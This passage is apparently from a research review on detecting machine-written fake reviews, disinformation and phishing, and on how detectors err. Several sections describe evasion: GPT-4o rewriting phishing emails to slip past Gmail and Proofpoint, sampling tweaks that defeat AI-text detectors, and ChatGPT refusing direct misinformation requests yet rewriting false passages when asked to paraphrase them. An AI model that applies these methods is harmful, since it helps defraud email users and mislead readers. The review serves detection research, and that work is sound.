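In *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs*, Liu and Poesio start from the same idea. They say current machine-written fakes are easier to recognise because language models, especially small ones, lack knowledge of the subject being reviewed. They set out to produce more realistic fakes for training detectors by supplying that knowledge from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them.

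Somebody else's review is an easier source of detail. In *Combat AI With AI*, Gambetti and Han (2023) had GPT-3 write a new review based on each of 12,000 restaurant reviews by Yelp's vetted "elite" users. One diner had praised the shrimp and grits and complained about a long wait for food, and GPT-3's version includes the same dish and the same wait. It would show little of the vagueness that a classifier might use to detect an invented visit, since its details come from a real one.

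This plain rewriting left many signs of machine writing. A small language model that Gambetti and Han trained on these reviews distinguished GPT-3's versions from human reviews with 95.5% accuracy. A much simpler classifier based on word counts reached 85%. A ready-made AI-text detector that OpenAI had released in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, detected only 65% of the machine versions and wrongly flagged about 12% of the human ones.

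None of these percentages measures how well a detector recognises deceit. GPT-3's account of the shrimp and grits is about as accurate as the original. It becomes a fake review when someone who never ate at the restaurant posts it, even though the text doesn't change.

### Why people and chatbots do worse than trained classifiers

The most pessimistic result on fake reviews comes from Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write 25 more. They first studied real reviews, then told o1 to imitate them by using varied lengths, slang, uneven punctuation and about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

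The team asked 288 people in the UK to say whether a person or an AI had written each review. They were right 50.8% of the time and caught 36% of the fakes. They were especially suspicious of praise, which helped them spot positive fakes but also led them to mistake real positive reviews for fakes. None of the seven leading chatbots tested was right more than half the time, and on average they caught 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 labelled every review real, which gave it an accuracy of exactly 50%. The model that wrote the fakes, o1, recognised about 1% of them.

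Meng and colleagues conclude that humans and machines can't distinguish fake reviews from real ones, and that review sites without trustworthy purchase verification are open to mechanised fraud. Their claim about machines goes further than their experiment, because they tested chatbots given only a prompt and didn't train a classifier on examples of o1's reviews.

Training examples make a large difference to accuracy. Ignat and colleagues' best classifier was 94.8% accurate after training on 16,000 reviews. With only 200, it was 76.6% accurate, not far above the 71.5% that native speakers managed. Most of the improvement came with the first 2,000 examples. A chatbot judging one review at a time is in a similar position to the native speakers. It can draw on general patterns in machine writing, but has no examples of this kind of review written by this model.

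The prompts also differed, with GPT-4 instructed to be consistent and o1 to be as messy as real customers. The Booking.com test had an accidental cue, because people reviewing a hotel on Booking.com mention the site, which made "Booking" the most characteristic word of the real reviews. A classifier can learn this without learning anything about deception or machine writing. The 94.8% probably overstates how well a classifier would do against a scammer who takes some care with the prompt.

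It is harder to tell how many signs of a fake Meng and colleagues removed from o1's text. They found no significant differences between the real and fake reviews on thirteen features, such as length and number of mistakes, but they had only 25 reviews of each kind. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 25 reviews in each group, the gap has to be about 0.4 to be significant. Giorgi and colleagues used the same test on groups of 400, and ten of the thirteen gaps they found between ChatGPT and honest guests were smaller than 0.4, so a test with 25 reviews in each group would have missed most of them. The fakes by o1 averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, a difference that could be chance or a cue that a trained classifier would pick up.

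Neither people nor chatbots without training for the task can reliably spot these reviews. A classifier trained on o1's reviews would probably beat both, though perhaps by less than the 95% results suggest.

### From human fakes to machine fakes

A review site that trained a classifier on human fakes before 2022 needs to know how many machine fakes it will catch. Finding out requires a transfer test, in which a classifier trained on human fakes is tested on machine fakes. None of these experiments includes one. Ott and colleagues had only human fakes, and Ignat and colleagues deliberately left them out. Giorgi and colleagues had the data for the test, with honest reviews, human lies and machine reviews of the same 20 hotels, but they trained a new classifier for each pair. The large dataset in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* has 78,000 reviews by six language models and a smaller set by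 three others. Researchers can use it to test whether AI-text detectors work on unfamiliar models, but that is transfer between language models, not from human fakes to machine fakes.

The high scores in the table above can't stand in for the missing test, because machine reviews can be very different from honest ones in ways that a fixed classifier ignores. A classifier trained to separate ChatGPT's reviews from those of honest guests learns whatever distinguishes ChatGPT. One trained on human lies learns to use signs such as mentions of husbands and vacations, and gives little weight to anything that doesn't help it detect human lies. For example, average word length and word count together identified ChatGPT's reviews almost perfectly, but average word length was nearly useless against paid writers, so the older classifier would have given it little weight.

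The limited evidence is mixed. Giorgi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the paid writers' than to the honest guests' on most traits. They report this for 11 of 13 traits, but the distances they list show it for 9. They think deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a model wrote it. If so, a classifier trained on fake reviews written by people should catch at least some written by machines, and the city names in GPT-4's reviews would help it.

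One of the fake reviews that Ignat and colleagues print praises "extremely helpful" staff and a "central location". In the 2011 classifier, "helpful" and "location" were signs of honesty. The review also lacks "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "I", which were signs of deception, so that classifier might well have classified it as genuine. One example proves little, but it shows how a fake review could go undetected without anyone trying to evade the detector.

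These studies therefore don't show how much accuracy detectors lose on machine-written fake reviews. They do show that a site with a few thousand examples from the model that writes the fakes can train a good replacement detector, at least when the prompts haven't been carefully refined. However, the replacement would mostly detect machine authorship, because the studies treat every honest review as human-written. It could flag an honest complaint that a tourist had translated with ChatGPT.

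### What platform figures can and can't show

Scammers can save money by having language models write their fake reviews. The 400 human-written fakes from 2011 cost a dollar each and took two weeks to collect. Ignat and colleagues paid 250 to 300 dollars for 10,000 reviews by GPT-4, or about three cents each, and prices have fallen a lot since.

Platforms' own figures don't show how many scammers have switched to language models. Gambetti and Han cite a 2021 Tripadvisor report that classed over 2 million reviews, or 3.6%, as fraudulent. They also cite a 2022 article reporting that Yelp's software had filtered out 4.3 million of 19.6 million reviews, or 22%, as suspicious. Neither figure separates machine-written from human-written fakes, and both are now old. The two rates may differ more because of the companies' rules than because of their reviewers, since "suspicious" is a much looser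 standard than "fraudulent".

Newer totals of this kind would have a similar problem, because a platform can count only the fakes it catches. If language models made fakes harder to catch, removals could fall while the number of fakes rose. A rise in removals could come from more fakes, a better filter or a lower threshold. The UK government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, but Meng and colleagues note that its definition included reviews by people as well as by AI.

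Gambetti and Han tried to measure directly how common machine-written reviews are. They ran their classifier on 131,266 Yelp reviews of New York restaurants that ordinary users had posted from 2021 onwards and that had passed Yelp's filter. It flagged 8.48% of them at the threshold that had worked best in testing, and 0.10% at a threshold of 0.99.

False alarms matter more than the choice of threshold. In the test on elite reviews, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4.2% of human writing. If it had the same error rate on ordinary reviews, about half of the 8.48% it flagged could be false alarms, and the true share of machine-written reviews would be a little under 5%. But the error rate may differ, because ordinary users don't write like elite ones. The flagged reviews took about half as long to read as the others and were more positive, so the classifier may have flagged short, positive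 reviews by real people.

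## Why disinformation detectors err in both directions

Researchers who study false news have run the transfer test that is missing for fake reviews. They have true and false articles by people and by language models, so they can count both the machine-written fakes that a classifier trained on human writing misses and the true stories it flags. Their results seem to conflict. In September 2023, one study found that fake-news classifiers flag machine-written articles too often, even true ones, and often miss human-written fakes, while another found that misinformation is harder to detect when a machine writes it.

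The two teams used different kinds of detector, and only one trained its detectors on examples. Those examples explain much of the conflict between the teams' results.

### Two findings from 2023

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, started from two collections of true and fake articles, GossipCop for celebrity news and PolitiFact for politics. They gave ChatGPT the headline and summary of each fake article and had it write a new fake, which produced 4,084 gossip articles and 97 political ones. Then they fine-tuned ten small pretrained models, including RoBERTa, on true gossip articles by people, fake ones by people and fake ones by ChatGPT.

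On new gossip articles, the large version of RoBERTa caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes and 78% of the human ones. All ten models caught at least 97.9% of the machine fakes, but only 56 to 78% of the human fakes. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles, RoBERTa flagged 76% of the paraphrases as fake, compared with 19% of true articles by people. Two of the researchers compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and rated them about equally readable and authentic, so bad writing doesn't explain the difference.

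The training set explains this. Every machine-written article in it was fake, so any sign of machine authorship was also a reliable sign of falsehood, and the deception classifier became largely an AI-text detector. When the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training set, RoBERTa flagged only 9% of such articles as fake in testing, and it caught 84% of human-written fakes, up from 78%. Removing the features that most distinguished machine fakes from human ones worked less well. A simpler classifier without those features caught more human fakes (54%, up from 47%) but also flagged more true articles by people (28%, up from 23%).

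Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked general-purpose language models, including GPT-4, whether texts were true, rather than training a classifier. The texts were human-written false stories about politics, celebrities and Covid, plus three versions of each by ChatGPT. It paraphrased the story, rewrote it to be more convincing in a "serious, calm and informative" style, and wrote an article from only the opening sentences. ChatGPT refused 95 of 100 direct requests to write misinformation, but none of 100 requests to paraphrase a false passage and none of 100 to make one more convincing.

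These are the shares of false political stories that GPT-4 and ten recruited people recognised as false:

| Version of the story | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 48.6% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Paraphrase | 41.7% | 56.0% | 38.4% |
| Calmer, more convincing rewrite | 34.8% | 53.6% | 24.2% |
| New article from the opening sentences | 22.0% | 41.6% | 21.4% |

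Plain rewriting lowered GPT-4's score by about 7 points, and rewriting meant to gain a reader's trust lowered it by about 14. The new articles passed as true most often, but they are the weakest evidence about style, because ChatGPT had to make up most of their content and may have left out some of the original falsehoods.

All the human figures may be low because each person judged about 650 items. *Can Humans Tell?*, which collected 2,318 judgments of news from 1,054 people in 2026, found that accuracy drops after about 30 items in a row. Chen and Shu shuffled the items, so tiredness shouldn't have favoured one version over another. The 2026 participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written from human-written news for any of the six models tested, which suggests that people still get little help from the way machine text reads.

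A more serious problem is that Chen and Shu tested only false stories, so they report detection rates without false alarm rates. GPT-4 may have become worse at telling true stories from false ones when ChatGPT wrote them, or it may simply have been more likely to label anything ChatGPT wrote as true. In the second case, it would also have wrongly flagged fewer true stories.

The loss of accuracy also nearly disappears on GossipCop, the collection that Su, Zhuo and colleagues used for training. GPT-4 detected 3.8% of the human-written gossip fakes and between 4.6 and 5.3% of ChatGPT's versions. It classified almost any celebrity story as real, so rewriting the fakes could hardly lower its detection rate.

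The two findings are therefore compatible. The classifiers were trained on thousands of examples in which text in a machine's style was fake. GPT-4 had no such examples, and it probably treated calm, orderly articles as more credible than clumsy ones. Neither result holds for the other kind of detector.

Untrained judges have also improved a great deal since 2023. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), a benchmark of fake news written with AI, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 10% on articles from direct prompts and 2% on articles that slightly misrepresented the facts. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, scored 73% and 49%, and Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better. Chen and Shu's low detection rates are therefore an outdated guide to what a good judge can do. It is less clear whether such judges still find machine-written fakes harder to detect than human-written ones, because testing this requires human-written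 fakes with the same content. Some of the improvement could also come from a greater tendency to label any article fake, whether or not it is true.

### One classifier, six training sets

Chen and Shu thought trained classifiers were impractical against machine-written misinformation, because people struggle to recognise it and therefore to label it. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, found that these labels may not be needed. They reused the gossip articles, fine-tuned the same models on different mixtures, and tested them on true and false articles, both human-written and machine-written.

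They describe three phases. In the "Human Legacy" phase, people write all the true news in the training set. In "Transitional Coexistence", ChatGPT has paraphrased half of it, and in "Machine Dominance" it has paraphrased all of it. Within each phase they varied the share of fakes by ChatGPT from none to all. These are some of the results for the large RoBERTa:

| True articles in training | Fakes in training | Human fakes caught | Machine fakes caught | Human true articles flagged | Machine true articles flagged |
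|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 77.9% | 85.4% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Human | Half machine | 75.4% | 99.8% | 19.4% | 80.5% |
| Human | Machine | 12.1% | 99.8% | 2.5% | 80.2% |
| Half machine | Human | 79.9% | 20.4% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| Half machine | Half machine | 84.0% | 99.3% | 33.4% | 13.2% |
| Machine | Human | 92.2% | 4.4% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

The same model caught anywhere from 4% to nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes, depending on its training set. When the fake articles in training included machine-written text and the true ones did not, it labeled about 80% of true machine-written articles as fake, much as Su, Zhuo and colleagues had found. When all the true articles in training were machine-written and all the fakes were written by humans, it made the opposite mistake and labeled almost everything by ChatGPT as true.

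The top row shows the transfer test, in which the large RoBERTa had been trained only on human writing. It caught a larger share of ChatGPT's fakes than of human ones, and flagged only about 4 points more of the true articles. Of the ten models trained only on human writing, eight did better on machine fakes than on human ones, and the other two did worse by 4 and 10 points. On this evidence, fake-news classifiers from before ChatGPT did not become useless when ChatGPT began writing the fakes.

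The test was fairly easy, though. ChatGPT wrote each fake from the headline and summary of a human-written one, so the two kinds share celebrities and plots. A classifier that had learned which sort of gossip tends to be false could apply the same patterns to both. All the machine text came from one 2023 model, and newer models may write quite differently. Stories invented from scratch may also have less in common with older fakes.

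Changing the articles' topic hurt the detector's accuracy much more than changing their author. When Su, Cardie and Nakov ran the human-trained RoBERTa on political articles, its detection rate for machine fakes fell from 85 to 78%, but the share of true human articles it flagged rose from 16 to 69%. The test used only 97 political fakes of each kind and 194 true human articles, so the figures are rough, but a rise of more than 50 points is too large to be noise. The true articles in this collection also tend to be far longer than the fakes, while the classifier had learned from gossip articles in which the two were of similar length.

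Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training on human writing alone if the detector will be used on the same kind of news it was trained on. For other kinds of news, they recommend adding both true and fake machine-written articles, because detectors trained on the mixture usually lost less accuracy on a new subject. DeBERTa's detection rate for machine-written fakes, for example, fell by almost nothing instead of about 22 points. They also advise keeping the share of machine text in training below the share expected in use, because classifiers pick up on machine style so readily.

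Even on familiar news, whether the mixture is worth using depends on how many true articles are machine-written. A classifier trained on equal parts of all four kinds caught more fakes by both people and ChatGPT, but it flagged 33.4% of true human-written articles, compared with 16.3% for the human-trained classifier. On true machine-written articles, it flagged 13.2%, compared with 20.1%. The mixed classifier therefore raises fewer false alarms overall only when more than about 71% of true articles are machine-written. The actual share seems to be lower. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, though a news agency may use these tools more or less than the average site. A different threshold could also narrow the gap between the two classifiers.

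The fourth row of the table may show the training mixture that owners of classifiers are most likely to create by accident. An owner who wants to keep a classifier current can easily collect recent articles from reputable outlets, and some of those articles will be machine-polished. Confirmed new fakes are harder to get, so the owner keeps the old human-written ones. RoBERTa trained on this sort of mixture caught 20% of machine-written fakes, far fewer than the version trained on no machine text, so updating only the real articles can be worse than leaving the training set unchanged.

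### Style as a stand-in for falsehood

Besides machine authorship, a fake-news classifier can use tone as a shortcut, since reputable outlets tend to sound calmer than unreliable ones. Before language models, a propagandist who wanted to sound like a wire service needed a writer who could imitate that style.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, measured how much classifiers depend on style. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and ran thirteen detectors on the rewritten articles. The articles came from GossipCop, PolitiFact and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), which contains satire, hoaxes and propaganda as well as reliable news. RoBERTa's macro F1 fell by 3 points on GossipCop, 11 on PolitiFact and 30 on LUN.

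The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a fall of up to 38%. This is a fall of 38 points, from 71.0 to 32.6 on LUN, for LLaMA2-13B, which the researchers prompted for a verdict without training it for the task. Guessing would score about 50 on a balanced test like this one, so LLaMA2-13B must have relied on style fairly consistently, labelling disguised fake articles as real and disguised real ones as fake.

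These falls in score combine missed fakes with false alarms, because the researchers disguised the true articles as well as the fakes. A variation in their experiment indicates that false alarms were a large part of the falls. When they restyled the true articles after *The Sun*, a British tabloid, instead of the *Enquirer*, and kept CNN as the model for the fakes, RoBERTa's score on LUN rose from 52.5 to 68.3, recovering more than half of the 30 points it had lost. Switching the fakes from CNN to the *New York Times* changed the score by about one point.

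Only one of the two disguises is realistic. A propagandist has an obvious reason to imitate CNN, but hardly anyone would rewrite an accurate report to sound like the *Enquirer*. The experiment is a good test of whether a classifier relies on style, but the drop probably overestimates how many disguised fakes would get past it.

Wu and colleagues also built a classifier, SheepDog, that is meant to ignore style. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone, such as "objective and professional", and one in a lurid tone, such as "sensational". The training procedure then penalises the classifier for three things:

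- a wrong verdict on the original article
- verdicts on the two rewrites that differ from its verdict on the original, with the difference measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence
- failing to predict which faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in the fake articles.

The total penalty is the plain sum of the three. A classifier that relies on an excited tone will change its verdict between the sober and the lurid version, and training pushes it towards features that the two versions share. These are the macro F1 scores:

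| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

On restyled articles, SheepDog recovered all of RoBERTa's loss on GossipCop and LUN, but less than half of it on PolitiFact. It still scored lower on restyled articles than on the originals in all three collections. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewrites. Without them, the score on restyled LUN articles was 53.3, about the same as ordinary RoBERTa's, whereas leaving out the list of faults lowered the score by less than a point on each collection.

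LUN gained the most because it contained the most stylistic cues for the classifier to learn. Its satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a recognisable style. The test articles also come from publishers that don't appear in the training data, so a classifier that had memorised how particular sites write was at a disadvantage even before any restyling.

SheepDog's accuracy does not appear to depend much on training with rewrites by GPT-3.5, the model that also wrote the test articles. A version trained on rewrites by LLaMA2 scored almost as well on GossipCop and PolitiFact, and about 4 points lower on LUN. The attack was mild, however, because the prompts named a newspaper and did not use the detector's verdicts. A fake-news generator that learns from those verdicts would be a harder test.

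The 2026 experiments on tone by Tahmasebi and colleagues and by Singh and Goyal suggest that style still misleads untrained judges.

Paraphrasing hurts detectors less when it doesn't imitate a newspaper. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, trained seventeen detectors, from decision trees to a fine-tuned Llama, and had three language models paraphrase the test texts. On a collection of about 10,500 items about Covid, every detector did worse on every set of paraphrases, but F1 fell by only about 1 to 7 points. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0 to 92.2 on paraphrases by GPT and to 87.7 on those by Pegasus, an older and smaller model.

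Das and Dodge conclude that "LLM laundering" can be an effective way to evade detectors. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small losses, and they paraphrased the real items too, so some of the extra errors are probably false alarms. Pegasus caused the largest losses, but it also preserved meaning least well, at least on the Covid texts. When a detector classified a Pegasus paraphrase differently from the original, it may have been responding to the changed content rather than the changed style.

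Their other collection, LIAR, contains short statements by politicians, each with one of six labels from "true" to "pants on fire". On LIAR, the paraphrases raised some scores and lowered others with no consistent pattern. The detectors' F1 scores on the human originals were only about 0.2, so paraphrasing could not lower them much.

To find out why the Covid detectors failed, Das and Dodge used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a detector's classification. In one fake item that BERT had correctly labelled fake, the words "hoax" and "misinformation" counted heavily towards that label. Llama's paraphrase referred to an essential tip and to verifying accuracy, and BERT labelled it real. The researchers suspect that paraphrasing often makes a text's tone more positive or negative without changing its meaning. The tone shifted greatly in about 7% of GPT's paraphrases, but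 they didn't test whether those were the texts the detectors got wrong.

A shift in tone could still matter on a large scale. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average positive-sentiment score of website text was about twice as high for AI-generated or AI-assisted sites as for others. If a classifier has learned to associate alarm and anger with falsehood, a model's tendency to write positive text would help a fake pass, even if the person who requested it didn't know the classifier existed.

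### How much disinformation machines write

How much these laboratory results matter depends partly on how often language models write real disinformation. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with two AI-text detectors that they had fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2. They counted a text as machine-written if one detector rated it as certainly machine-written and the other didn't rate it as certainly human-written. Their main collection, MultiClaim, contains social media posts that match claims professional fact-checkers have examined, with about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023.

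The detectors flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The share varied by language and was 4.7% for Polish and 4.2% for French. In a separate sample of posts about the 2024 US election, the share rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November.

Such small shares are hard to tell apart from false alarms. On a benchmark of social media posts, the combined detectors wrongly flagged 1.08% of human texts, a larger share than they flagged in all of 2021. On another benchmark, with essays and news, they wrongly flagged 5.8%. Macko and colleagues argue that at least 93% of flagged texts in their benchmarks were machine-written, and infer that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were too. But machines wrote roughly half or more of the texts in those benchmarks. If machines had written 2% of the posts, only about half of those the same detectors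 flagged would be machine-written.

A better estimate corrects for both kinds of error. If q is the share of posts flagged, t the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the true share is (q − a) / (t − a). The rates from the social media benchmark, where t was 49.9%, give about 1.6% for 2023 and slightly less than zero for 2021, while those from a third benchmark give about 3% for 2023. The level is therefore uncertain, but the increase is more believable because a constant false alarm rate would affect both years equally. It corresponds to a rise of roughly 2 percentage points in machine-written posts, if the mix of languages and the way people write didn't change much between 2021 and 2023.

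Those figures are now old, and fact-checkers see only a small and unusual sample, mostly claims that have spread widely. Machine-written posts that nobody shared wouldn't appear in it. Still, the 2023 and 2024 data make it unlikely that language models had taken over the writing of disinformation by then, as some people had feared.

The same study offers little support for treating machine authorship as a sign of falsehood. In a set of articles about US elections from 2023, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as machine-written. If half the articles were fake, 56% of the flagged ones would be fake, barely better than the 50% expected from picking at random. In MultiClaim, the detectors flagged 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those rated true. The 0.76% represents only about six of 786 posts.

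Dolezal and colleagues used 33 monthly samples of new websites, from August 2022 to May 2025, to test whether false statements were more common in months with more machine text. The rate wasn't significantly higher in those months, although three quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed that AI was making falsehoods more common. A comparison of 33 months could easily miss a small effect. But if machine text were mostly false, the rate of false statements should have risen noticeably as machine text grew from almost none to about a third of new sites.

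### AI-text detectors on short posts

A platform might still want to know which posts a machine wrote, for example to look for a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. Short posts are hard to classify. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, took the first ten words of CNN articles, had small open models continue them, and cut both the continuations and the original articles to 500 characters. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human-written CNN text.

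The commercial detector GPTZero caught 88% of the posts by Zephyr, the model that was hardest to detect, when no attempt was made to evade detection. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, caught 86%. The researchers then tested two changes to Zephyr's settings, each of which only requires editing a number. When they raised the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, each detector caught 54%. When they instead penalised the model for repeating words, GPTZero was unaffected but Fast-DetectGPT caught only 24%.

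The team did train a detector that held up much better. It learned from the output of three models other than Zephyr and caught at least 84% of Zephyr's posts under every form of evasion they tried. But it also flagged 40% of human-written BBC articles as machine-written, compared with 6% of CNN articles, although the two sets differ mainly in that the BBC is a British outlet. GPTZero flagged 10% of the BBC articles and Fast-DetectGPT 5%. Many benchmarks check only machine text, and the team could have claimed to have the best detector available if it had done the same.

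GPTZero's normal settings are much more cautious, with a false alarm rate below 0.3% on both news sources, so its customers wouldn't have seen 10% of BBC articles flagged. Those settings would presumably also have caught fewer machine-written posts. All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are a poor guide to how today's products perform.

A newer benchmark, *Detecting the Machine* (2026), points to the same weakness. Researchers trained AI-text detectors on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested them on answers from five other models. When the kind of question stayed the same, a RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on every model. On a different collection of questions, a DeBERTa detector scored between 0.499 and 0.607, close to guessing, whichever model had written the answers. The five models were small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, so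 the test is weak evidence about the latest ones. But the results fit with those of the human-trained fake-news classifier on political articles, which also coped better with a new author than with a new subject.

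## What phishing filters lose in tests and in use

Researchers can test a spam filter by sending it emails and checking which ones reach the inbox, so they can measure losses in products that protect real mailboxes as well as in classifiers built for an experiment. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues tested three such products: Gmail's spam filter, the free program SpamAssassin, and Proofpoint, which companies buy to protect their employees' email. They also trained three simple classifiers that learn which words point to phishing: Naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM).

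### Six filters before and after rewriting

The team took 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones from the Nazario dataset, a public collection that many phishing studies use. GPT-4o rewrote the subject line and body of the phishing emails twice, once from instructions alone and once with three sample rewrites to follow. To get the emails past phishing detectors, the team told the model to leave out typical warning signs such as urgency. Both versions are therefore targeted rewriting, aimed at phishing detectors in general. GPT-4o never received a filter's results, so it couldn't adapt to any particular filter.

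The published counts need some interpretation. Phishing emails that a filter catches are true positives and those it misses are false negatives, so the two should add up to 600. For Gmail they add up to 584. The number of true positives also stays at 573 after the rewriting, although only the phishing emails changed. The counts make sense if the columns for true positives and true negatives are the wrong way round, so that the phishing emails sit under "TN" and "FN". This is an inference from the arithmetic, not something the paper states. On that reading, the filters missed this many of the 600 phishing emails:

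| Filter | Originals | Rewritten from instructions alone | Rewritten with samples to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| SVM | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |

Gmail's detection rate fell from 98% to 93% when GPT-4o had only instructions, and to 80.5% when it also had samples. Gmail's accuracy over all 1,200 emails fell only from 96.8% to 88.0%, but more than ten times as many phishing emails reached the inbox. Naive Bayes and the SVM, which used only the text, each missed about 30% of the emails in the last column.

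The samples made less difference with 400 fraud emails from another collection, most of which promised large sums of money or asked for personal details. Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 of the rewrites made from instructions alone and 51 of those made with samples. Proofpoint missed 1, 27 and 24, respectively.

The team looked at which words pushed the classifiers towards labelling an email as phishing, to see why the rewrites worked. The originals contained words such as "urgent" and "large payment", which pushed strongly towards that label. The rewrites used more neutral terms, such as "account update", that also occur in legitimate mail. Llama 3, one of five language models the team tried as detectors, gave similar reasons for its verdicts. It flagged a warning about a nearly full mailbox because the wording was meant to create urgency and panic. It classified the rewritten warning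 as a genuine notification with a convenient link, although the email was still meant to get the reader to click it.

The other language models lost accuracy too. GPT-4o missed 1 of the 400 original fraud emails and 35 of the rewrites it had produced itself with samples to follow. Gemini 1.5 missed 14 of the originals and 89 of the rewrites. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Since the team didn't alter the legitimate emails, the false alarm rates stayed at 4.5% for Gmail and 9.7% for the SVM. The experiment therefore can't show how these filters classify a legitimate email that an employee has polished with a language model.

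Retraining restored much of the accuracy the simple classifiers had lost. The team retrained them on a mixture of ordinary phishing and phishing that GPT-4 or Llama 3 had rewritten, then tested them only on rewritten phishing. The SVM caught 94.4%, an improvement of 12.86%, and the other two improved by 10 to 11%. The test included no legitimate emails, so it couldn't measure whether false alarms rose as well. They may have, if the classifiers learned to flag machine-written text as the fake-news detectors did. The test also covered only one round of retraining, in which the filter's owner already had examples of the attacker's method.

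### What a test account leaves out

The emails used to test phishing filters are often old. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same eight datasets. Apart from Nazario's, these consist mostly of emails from before 2010, and they often label ordinary spam as phishing. One email from 2005 offers a holiday and a Pentium PC. A filter that catches 99% of such messages may do much worse on a current scam, even one that a person wrote.

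Using old emails can also exaggerate the effect of a rewrite. These emails have been public for years, so a commercial filter may have been trained on them. If so, its accuracy on the originals comes partly from that training, and almost any change of wording would lower it. Having people rewrite the same emails would have shown how much of the loss was due to the language model. Afane and colleagues' phishing emails from the Nazario dataset were also very short, at no more than 350 characters, which gives a text classifier little text to classify.

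The labels in old collections can be wrong too. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) found that one email labeled as phishing in the Nazario dataset was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They looked into it because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept classifying the email and six rewrites of it as valid.

A test account also differs from a real mailbox. Afane and colleagues sent the emails to accounts they had set up and recorded where each email landed. A filter may catch more in real use, because a real campaign may send thousands of similar messages from addresses with a bad record, and the filter can use sender authentication and link checks to stop messages whose wording looks harmless. It may catch less if, for example, the attacker has taken over the account of a business the victim trusts.

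Different tests of the same product can give very different results. In Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara, Modesti and Golightly sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to three email services. Outlook let 96% of them through and Gmail 86%, whereas Gmail had stopped about 80% of even the hardest rewrites in the earlier test by Afane and colleagues. With 63 emails, the true share for Gmail could easily be 9 points higher or lower, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. Differences between the emails may explain some of it, since GPT-4o wrote these from scratch but kept the substance of known scams in the earlier test. The sending accounts may explain more. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much phishing reaches a typical Gmail inbox.

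Yahoo looked much better, blocking 90% of the phishing, but it also blocked 58 to 66% of the legitimate emails written by a model. Its filter probably rated most mail from these senders as suspicious, and phishing as only somewhat more so. The Teesside team separated the two kinds of email far better using style alone, with a classifier that relied on features such as the number of imperative verbs and the density of clauses. It was right 96% of the time, although that figure is uncertain too because the dataset is so small.

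### Larger and smaller tests

Toth and colleagues report that classical classifiers trained on older collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy, the largest reported loss, when tested on the E-PhishLLM dataset. Pajola and colleagues created the dataset by having GPT-4o-mini invent companies and employees, then write emails that those employees might receive. It contains 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German, half of them phishing.

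The 40-point loss can't all be attributed to the language model. Pajola and colleagues also trained classifiers on one older collection and tested them on others, none of which contain machine-written email, and the losses were about as severe. Logistic regression trained on a 2008 collection had an F1 of 0.98 on unseen emails from that collection and between 0.27 and 0.68 on the others. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, held up better, but its F1 still fell by an average of 0.14 to 0.48, depending on the training collection.

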